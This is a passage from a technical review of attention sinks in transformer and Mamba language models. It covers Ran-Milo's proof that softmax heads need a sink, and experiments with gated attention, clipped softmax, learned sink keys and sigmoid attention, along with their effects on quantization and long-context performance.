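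They also compared three methods of removing half of the model's weights. Two of the methods removed some sinks, and the resulting models benefited less from worked examples in the prompt than the model from the third method, which preserved the sinks. But the methods also differ in which other weights they preserve, so the lost sinks may not explain the smaller benefit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older explanations are right about the first token and that theirs applies to sinks that appear later and depend on the text.

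*SepLLM* (2024) goes further in treating separators as summaries. It lets each token attend only to the first few tokens, all earlier separators such as commas and periods, and its nearest neighbours. Much of the information from older text must then pass through the separators, which is possible in a decoder because a period can attend to the sentence before it. But a model trained with this mask has to store information in the separators, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what separators do in an ordinary model.

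In the other account of this kind, the sink organizes the model's computation instead of storing information about the text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links sinks to token vectors becoming less diverse in the middle layers. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, both appeared when the norm of the BOS vector became extremely large. The paper proposes that models mix tokens broadly in the early layers, compress their representations and mix little in the middle layers, and selectively refine the representations in the final layers.

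Long vectors are linked to compression partly by arithmetic. Suppose BOS has a vector of norm 1,000 and a hundred other tokens have vectors of norm 10. BOS then contributes 99% of the total squared length, so nearly all of that total lies in one direction, even if the other vectors are as varied as before. Compression in this sense doesn't mean ordinary tokens have lost information. The middle phase is less clear than the theory suggests, because Barbero and colleagues found the middle layers of Llama 3.1 to be more active than the others.

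*Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* reports that sinks and massive activations occur together largely because of how current transformers are designed, and that their functions are related but distinct. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* instead presents them as working together to limit mixing, with sinks reducing it among tokens other than the sink.

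Image tokens that act as sinks in vision-language models are another candidate for carrying information. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* tested this by removing them. In models with full attention, the freed attention went to the text's own sink rather than to the part of the image the question was about. These models' answers barely changed, so the image sinks evidently carried little that the models needed.

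*Table Search Using a Deep Contextualized Language Model* (2020) cites a study in which the vector at [SEP] worked about as well as the one at [CLS] for a downstream task, which suggests that it contains information about the text. This complicates the case that Clark and colleagues made about [SEP] but does not overturn it. A little information could reach [SEP] through the small share of attention that it gives to words, and fine-tuning could increase it. Heads that attend to [SEP] would still get almost none of this information if their value matrices shrink its vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues found.

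### A task that requires a sink

The experiments show what sinks do in particular models, while Ran-Milo proves that a softmax model needs them for one task.

The task is modelled on heads like the apostrophe head. Each text starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position *j*. Every vector has three coordinates that mark the token as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and at least two more that hold random content. BOS has no content. The model must output zero everywhere except at the trigger, where it must output the average of all tokens so far, leaving out BOS:

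$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}$$

A model's error here means its largest error at any position in any possible text. The theorem applies to a single layer with one softmax head. For any ε and δ above zero, there is an error level η such that if the head's error is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ, it gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger. As the error approaches zero, the weight on BOS at these positions must approach 1.

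The proof assumes that a head has a very small error but no such sink, and derives a contradiction:

1. BOS can attend only to itself and must output zero, so its projected value vector has a norm of at most η.
2. If there is no full sink, some ordinary position often gives a fixed share of its weight, at least γ, to an ordinary token.
3. That token must also work in a text of only two or three tokens, where there is almost nothing to cancel its contribution. Extra tokens can only lower its weight. Its weight times its value is therefore at most 4η in any text, so its value is at most 4η/γ, which is close to zero.
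4. This holds for a whole range of tokens, because the content is random. Among them are two tokens that differ clearly in just one content coordinate.
5. Now place each of the two directly before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but the head can barely read either token. It can only change how strongly it writes the trigger's own value, which is a single direction. With at least two content coordinates to choose from, one can pick a difference that this direction can't reproduce, so the head must make a large error.

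These steps cover positions before the trigger. For later positions, Ran-Milo shows that the trigger gets almost no weight, then moves it to the end of the text, which reduces the problem to the case already proved.

The third step rules out cancellation as an alternative. In the example of three vectors at 120 degrees, the values cancel only if all three tokens are present, so a head that must output zero for every prefix of a text can't rely on cancellation.

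The result is much weaker for models with several layers. At least one layer must have a near-total sink at one or more ordinary positions, but the theorem doesn't determine which layer or how many positions. It also applies only to stacks of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Ran-Milo trained small models with residual connections and several heads on texts of 16 tokens. In a model with two layers of two heads each, all four heads had strong sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads each, at least one head gave BOS almost no attention.

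### Solving the task without a sink

Ran-Milo then shows that softmax, not the task itself, forces the sink. The alternative head replaces negative scores with zero (ReLU) and divides each score by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS, so its weights don't have to sum to one.

In the construction, the score of position *k* for position *i* is

$$s_{ik} = x^{(i)}_{\text{trigger}} \left( x^{(k)}_{\text{trigger}} + x^{(k)}_{\text{ordinary}} \right)$$

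At an ordinary position, the first factor is zero, so all weights are zero and the head outputs zero. At the trigger, every token except BOS scores 1, and dividing by *j* − 1 gives the average. The head makes no error and never attends to BOS. The small models that Ran-Milo trained with ReLU attention also learned solutions without sinks, which agrees with what Guo and colleagues saw in their toy task. Language models without softmax are a separate test.

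The division matters because ReLU attention can't calculate an average by itself. If every token appeared twice, the sum would double but the average would stay the same. Ran-Milo notes that adding a similar division to softmax would not remove the need for a sink. The proof covers any attention whose weights sum to at least some positive constant and in which an extra token never raises another token's weight.

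### Other tasks and bidirectional attention

The theorem concerns heads that must combine a precise default output with an output that depends on the text. Ran-Milo expects a similar result for heads that retrieve one marked token, but has not proved it. The theorem does not cover heads that always have something to read, or language models that tolerate small unwanted outputs or correct them in a later layer.

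The default can also be nonzero. Adding a constant vector *c* to every value shifts every output by *c*. So if the task required *c* at ordinary positions and the average plus *c* at the trigger, the head would need the same sink, but the value at BOS would be close to *c*. The theorem therefore explains why a head with a fixed default needs a sink, whether the sink is a no-op or a broadcast.

Two steps of the proof rely on the causal mask. BOS needs a small value because it can attend only to itself, and the proof can infer something about long texts from short ones because a position can't attend to later tokens. Neither restriction holds in BERT, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply there.

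The argument can be adapted to a single head without a mask or position information by changing the task to include texts with only one or two ordinary tokens and texts without a trigger, and by giving each token at least three content coordinates. In a text with BOS and one ordinary token, the ordinary position must output zero. The token's weighted value must therefore cancel that of BOS, so the two lie along the same line, apart from a small error. A text with two ordinary tokens gives the same result for the attention from one to the other, and longer texts only lower these weights.

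If an ordinary token kept a fixed share of the weight, its value would have to lie almost exactly along that line too. The output at a trigger could then vary in only two directions, those of the BOS value and the trigger's value, but the correct average varies in at least three. So in texts without a trigger, nearly all the weight must go to BOS.

With both [CLS] and [SEP] in the text and one more content coordinate, the same reasoning requires only that the two kinds of special token together receive nearly all the weight, and doesn't determine how they share it. This might be relevant to BERT, where early layers favour [CLS] and later ones favour [SEP], but this version of the argument doesn't cover BERT's position vectors, residual connections, or many layers and heads.

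## What happens to sinks when softmax attention is changed

If heads attend to a sink because softmax gives them no other way to add nothing, sinks should disappear once heads have an alternative. Ran-Milo confirmed this in small models on one artificial task. Since 2023, several groups have tried giving language models such an alternative by letting the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, giving heads a learned place to put surplus attention, or keeping softmax and scaling down its output.

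### Switching heads off in BERT

*Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) approaches sinks through quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and energy. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, which must cover the full range of the numbers being stored. If activations range from −735 to 735, neighbouring values are almost 6 apart, so an ordinary activation of 1 rounds to zero.

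The three Qualcomm researchers recorded every activation more than six standard deviations from the mean in layers 10 and 11 of BERT-base. More than 97% of these outliers were at [SEP], periods and commas. In a head that they examined closely, almost all attention went to the same tokens, whose value vectors were small. They cite Clark and colleagues for the idea that this is a no-op, and they add an explanation of the outliers:

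1. To add almost nothing, a head must give [SEP] a much higher score than the other tokens.
2. Layer normalization limits the size of the vectors that the head receives. To produce the gap in scores anyway, the feed-forward network in the previous layer has to write a very large value at [SEP].
3. Softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero, so training keeps widening the gap and the outliers keep growing.

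Bondarenko and colleagues then tested two changes that let a head output zero without such a gap. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls below zero. In the version they settled on, the new weight is

$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; (1-\gamma)\,\alpha_{ij} + \gamma\right), \qquad \gamma < 0$$

With γ = −0.03, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero and no longer passes on a gradient. The BERT model was trained on texts of at most 128 tokens. A head that attends evenly to a 128-token text gives each token a weight of about 0.008, so its output is zero and it needs no sink.

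The second change, gated attention, keeps softmax but multiplies each head's output at each position by a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1. A small learned function computes the gate from the vector at that position. The gates increase BERT's size by less than 0.009%.

Both versions were trained from scratch, as were ordinary models for comparison. OPT is a family of decoders from Meta, and the model used here has 125 million parameters.

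| Model | Attention | Largest activation | Perplexity at full precision | Perplexity at 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | Ordinary | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT | Ordinary | 340 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| OPT | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| OPT | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |

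In BERT, clipping and the gate both worked as the explanation predicts. In OPT, only the gate did, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why clipping failed. The causal mask may be part of the reason. A BERT position can spread its attention over the whole text, but an early position in a decoder can attend to only a few tokens, so each gets too large a share to fall below the cutoff. With the settings that worked best for BERT, applied to OPT's 512-token texts, a position would need roughly 130 to 260 tokens to attend to before clipping could set all its attention weights to zero.

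These figures measure outliers, and Bondarenko and colleagues compared attention patterns only in examples. The experiment therefore supports their explanation of why outliers arise but does not show how much attention still went to [SEP].

### Adding one to the denominator

In 2023, Evan Miller proposed a smaller change in a post titled *Attention Is Off By One*. It adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

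$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator makes the attention weights sum to less than one, and if every score is very negative, they all approach zero. Xiao and colleagues point out that this change is the same as putting an extra token with an all-zero key and an all-zero value before the text. The dot product of any query with the zero key is 0, and the exponential of 0 is the 1 added to the denominator. Because the extra token's value is zero, attention to it contributes nothing to the output.

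Miller's change makes explicit something that ordinary sinks already do. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that a sink with a zero value vector acts as a gate. The head's output is what it would have been without the sink, multiplied by the share of attention that the sink leaves over. With σ for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, that share is

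$$1 - \alpha_{i,\text{sink}} = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} e^{s_{ij}} - s_{i,\text{sink}}\right)$$

In the earlier example with three content tokens that score 0 and a sink that scores 6, the gate is σ(1.1 − 6), or about 0.007. Miller's formula fixes the sink's score at 0, which raises the gate to 0.75. To return it to about 0.007, the head has to lower all three content scores to about −6. In a text of a thousand tokens, it would have to lower them all to about −12.

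Xiao and colleagues compared three models with 160 million parameters, all trained the same way for 143,000 steps. One used ordinary softmax, one used Miller's formula, which they call a "zero sink", and one had a learned sink token at the start of every training text. The table gives perplexity on a single book with a cache of 1,024 tokens, some of which come from the start of the text.

| Initial tokens kept | Ordinary softmax | Zero sink | Learned sink token |
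| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 27.87 | 29,214 | 1,235 |
| 1 | 18.49 | 19.90 | 18.01 |
| 2 | 18.05 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| 4 | 18.05 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with the learned token needs only one initial token, while the zero-sink model keeps improving until it has four, so it still relies on ordinary tokens at the start of the text. A model also depends more on a dedicated sink than on ordinary initial tokens. Without any initial tokens, perplexity rises to 1,235 in the model with the learned token but only to 27.87 in the ordinary one. Barbero and colleagues found a similar dependence on BOS in models trained with it always in first position.

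Xiao and colleagues do not explain why the zero sink worked less well than the learned token. The problem could be its key or its value, since both are fixed at zero, whereas training can adjust them for the learned token.

*From Attention to Activation* reports a much better result for the same formula. In GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters, the formula cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, with no effect on training stability or performance. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other finding, which is about the damage from deleting tokens rather than the share of attention they receive. A few heads could still depend on the first token even when its average share is 4%. The models also differ in architecture and training data, so a direct comparison would need both measurements on the same model.

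### Sinks as key biases

Experiments by Gu and colleagues help separate the effect of the key from that of the value. In one version of their small models, they gave each head an extra learned key and fixed its value at zero. This differs from Miller's formula only in that the key is learned.

| Addition to each head | Sink rate on the addition | Sink rate on the first token | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
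| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

A learned key completely replaces the first token as the sink, even when the key's value is zero. The zero sink in the StreamingLLM experiment was therefore probably weak more because its key was fixed than because its value was zero. A learned value without a key, which adds a constant vector to the head's output, leaves the first-token sink almost unchanged. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks act as "key biases", which absorb attention without contributing to the output.

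The sink rate quadruples when a dedicated key is available, while the loss hardly changes. Many heads without a first-token sink evidently use the dedicated key as one. A low sink rate in a small model therefore doesn't show that its heads have no use for a sink.

Gu and colleagues then fixed the extra key's value at a nonzero vector and varied its length.

| Length of the fixed value vector | Sink rate on the extra key | Sink rate on the first token |
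| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

As the vector gets longer, the sink that forms during training shifts from the extra key back to the first token. This is good causal evidence for the no-op account, because a head that only had to limit mixing could have kept using a long constant vector. However, the vector's direction was arbitrary. The model might still use a long vector if its direction were learned, as apparently happens in the broadcast sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in image models.

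### Removing the division

All of these variants keep some form of softmax. Gu and colleagues also replaced it with the sigmoid function, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. They trained one version that uses these weights directly and another that divides them by their sum, as softmax does. To compare sink rates, they also divided the first version's weights by their sum, but only for the measurement.

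| Function applied to the scores | Divided by the sum | Sink rate | Validation loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |

The two sigmoid models differ only in whether the attention weights are divided by their sum, so comparing them is the cleanest test of the sum-to-one rule. Sinks form with the division, as they do under softmax, but hardly form without it, so the exponential function is not the cause. ELU plus one, which also gives only positive weights, produces hardly any sinks without the division. The difference between the sigmoid models fits Ran-Milo's theorem, which covers normalized attention in general, not only softmax.

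At a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with unnormalized sigmoid weights. The loss was 3.07 with softmax and 3.10 with the sigmoid, which correspond to perplexities of about 21.5 and 22.2. The sigmoid had done slightly better than softmax in the 60-million-parameter models but did slightly worse at this size. The larger sigmoid model had no massive activations, and Gu and colleagues fine-tuned it without trouble.

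### Gating in a large model

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, returned to gating at a much larger scale. The group, most of it from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token, on 400 billion tokens. Their gate multiplies each coordinate of a head's output by its own number between 0 and 1:

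$$o_i = W_O\left(\sigma(W_g x_i) \odot \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\right)$$

Here ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. The gate depends on $x_i$, the vector at the attending position, so it can suppress the head's output at one position and let it through at the next.

The comparison covered more than 30 variants. For seven of the models, the table gives the share of attention on the first token, the largest activation (averaged over layers) and the perplexity.

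| Gate | First token's share | Largest activation | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One number per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

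Only gates that can close a single head at a single position reduce the first token's share of attention to a few percent. Weaker variants can't do this. A gate that can't fall below 0.5 never switches a head off, and it leaves the sink almost intact. A gate shared across heads can't close one head while keeping another open. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that the head reads, so it shrinks that token's value for every later position, whether or not the head's function applies there.

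The attention weights in all these models still sum to one. When the gate is closed, a head must distribute its attention, but the distribution no longer affects the output. The sum-to-one rule thus leads to a strong sink only when the head has no other way to switch off.

A gate must also learn to close before it can replace a sink. Rizwan and colleagues added the same kind of gate to models with about a million parameters. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, but it had ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the model without gates, so they call the comparison inconclusive. Their gates stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 after 1,500 steps, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen experiment, so the heads still largely needed a sink.

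### What open-weight models use

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use a method between Miller's formula and a learned key. Each head has a learned number *b*, and the denominator of its softmax includes $e^b$ in place of Miller's 1. Each head thus has its own learned threshold, but that threshold is the same for every query. Yang and Song strengthened the sinks in gpt-oss by altering its residual stream, so the sinks remain at least in part.

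The Chinese company MiniMax tried the same design but decided against it, judging that the results did not justify the extra parameters and complexity. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the learned sink absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

In Gu and colleagues' small models, by contrast, a learned key displaced the first-token sink entirely. This may be because a key gives each query its own score, while a single learned number is the same for every query. Another possibility is that some heads use the first token's value vector. Cunningham and Cirone found that Llama 3.1 predicts worse when this vector shrinks, and neither a learned number nor a zero value could replace it. MiniMax's result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

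According to Rizwan and colleagues, Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 layers with a fixed-size memory and 24 that combine softmax attention with a gate like Qwen's. Moonshot published benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of sinks. An average sink rate would cover only the 24 softmax layers, because the other 69 do not distribute attention over positions.

Leading developers have made different choices. Gated attention has the strongest published evidence, and the Qwen team's paper on it won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2025.

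### Accuracy and training stability

Removing sinks does little by itself to improve accuracy. In Gu and colleagues' models, the learned keys eliminated the first-token sink and lowered the loss by only 0.01. Xiao and colleagues' learned sink token barely changed results on standard benchmarks. Accuracy on ARC's easier questions, for example, went from 45.2% to 45.6%.

Qwen's gate lowered perplexity and raised accuracy from 58.79% to 60.82% on MMLU and from 52.92% to 55.27% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But much of the improvement in perplexity doesn't depend on removing the sink. The gate limited to values above 0.5 kept the sink and still achieved almost half of the improvement. The gate on the value vectors achieved more than three quarters of it, with 29.7% of attention still on the first token.

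Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value matrix and the output projection combine into a single linear map. A gate between them lets the head compute more complicated functions. Normalizing each head's output has a similar effect without a gate, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847. Extra parameters explain little of the benefit, because a model with 16 more query heads, which add as many parameters as the best gate, only reached a perplexity of 5.953.

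The gate also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model, doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 in the ordinary version, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 in the gated version. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations make the model less vulnerable to rounding errors during training. Normalizing the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers before adding them to the residual stream also stabilized the ordinary model, which reached a perplexity of 7.407 at the higher rate. This suggests that the large activations, rather than the sink, caused the instability.

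### Quantization

For quantization, too, the outliers matter more than the attention pattern. Bondarenko and colleagues treated the outliers and the pattern as one problem, and both of their changes solved it in BERT. The gate helped less in larger decoders. In a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, it lowered the 8-bit perplexity from 989.6 to 29.95, still more than twice the full-precision perplexity of 12.21.

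Later experiments greatly reduced either outliers or sinks while the other persisted. In the Qwen experiment, the gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation by almost 90%, while the first token kept more than half of its former share of attention. In *From Attention to Activation*, Miller's formula removed the first-token sink from GPT-2, but large activations persisted in certain coordinates at all positions.

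That paper traces these remaining outliers to Adam, which scales each parameter's updates separately and can therefore favour particular coordinates. It measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and rises when a few values are extreme. Models trained with Adam had a kurtosis of 140, while those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had about 3 but predicted text less well. In Guo and colleagues' toy model, plain gradient descent likewise produced sinks without the long vectors.

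To keep Adam's speed, the paper introduces OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before applying Adam's adjustments, so that the adjustments don't favor any coordinate of the model. With both changes, a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 13.3, which rose only to 13.6 when the researchers stored its weights in 4 bits with a very basic method. The same method raised the perplexity of OpenAI's own GPT-2 XL from 23.2 to 7,981.8. The comparison shows that the new training makes quantization easy. It doesn't show that ordinary models can't run at 4 bits, because more elaborate methods raise their perplexity much less.

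### Long texts

The clearest benefit appears when a model processes texts longer than those it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a gated one on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Without further training, they extended both to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a method that rescales the position encoding. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of long-text tests.

| Text length | Ordinary | Gated |
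| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000, before the extension | 79.50 | 79.77 |
| 4,000, after the extension | 82.90 | 88.13 |
| 32,000, after the extension | 37.94 | 72.88 |
| 64,000, after the extension | 37.51 | 66.60 |
| 128,000, after the extension | 31.65 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the two models scored almost the same, so the sink did no visible harm at the trained length. After it, the ordinary model lost more than half of its score at 32,000 tokens. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relies on a fine balance between the sink's scores and those of other tokens, that changing the position encoding upsets this balance, and that a gate doesn't depend on it. They did not test this directly, and their gated model differs from the ordinary one in more ways than its sink. A model with a learned key and no gate would be a useful comparison.

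Results at a million tokens are still missing. In the title of their September 2026 study, Rizwan and colleagues ask whether new attention mechanisms fix sinks at that length, but their experiments stop at 768 tokens. They set out a test for Kimi K3 with criteria fixed in advance. The sink would count as fixed if the first token's share of attention stayed below 5% at every length, and as not fixed if it exceeded 20% at any length. The small models in their experiments scored at most 34.9% on a retrieval task where returning any candidate answer from the text would score 25%, so they provide little evidence about how sinks affect retrieval.

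### Mamba

Mamba language models don't use softmax attention, so they seem to offer a natural test of whether sinks come from the sum-to-one rule. If they do, Mamba shouldn't have them. A Mamba model reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size memory. At each token *j*, a learned step size Δ determines how strongly the model writes the token into memory and how much of the old content it erases.

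Mamba has no attention weights, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) shows how to calculate an equivalent. Written out in full, each output of a Mamba layer is a weighted sum of earlier inputs. For one channel (roughly, one coordinate), the weight of token *j* at a later position *i* is

$$w_{ij} = \left(x_i^\top S\, x_j\right)\, \Delta(x_j)\, \exp\!\left(-a \sum_{k=j+1}^{i} \Delta(x_k)\right)$$

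where *S* is a learned matrix and *a* a learned positive number. The weights don't have to sum to one and can be negative. The last factor makes the memory of a token fade as new ones arrive, which should put the first token at a disadvantage.

In *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B. They adapted the sink rate to these hidden weights and sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in each layer. The weights were spread fairly evenly in the early layers but shifted toward the first token with depth, and by the last layers nearly every position concentrated on it.

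They also prove that, in a simplified Mamba whose channels share one step size, the vectors of later tokens almost always converge to the direction of the first token's vector or its opposite. This convergence doesn't explain the measured sink, because if all the vectors became identical, the first two factors in the formula would be the same for every token, and the fading would give the most recent token the largest weight.

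Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, report a different pattern, which they call a "state sink". In two generations of Mamba, the step size is unusually large at BOS and at line breaks. They attribute this to Mamba's gating and not to any normalization. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, disabling the channels that respond specifically to BOS raised the loss on the next eight tokens by 2.13 more than disabling the same number of random channels. With these BOS channels disabled, the model also went from finding a planted fact in 30 of 30 texts to finding it in none.

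A large step size is nearly the opposite of a no-op, because it writes the current token strongly and erases what came before. That would be useful at the start of a text or a line. A Mamba channel can perform a no-op by keeping its step size near zero. Jiang and Zhang also compared their measure with four others and found that the measures mostly selected different parts of the model, so whether a part of Mamba counts as a sink depends heavily on the definition.

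Both studies find that Mamba treats the first token specially. If they are right, the sum-to-one rule can't be the only source of first-token dominance. But neither shows that Mamba has the kind of sink found in BERT and GPT-2. Mamba's hidden weights have no fixed total, so a channel can give the first token 90% of a total that is close to zero. To settle the question for Falcon-Mamba, researchers would have to measure how much the first token adds to each channel's output and how the model's predictions change without it.
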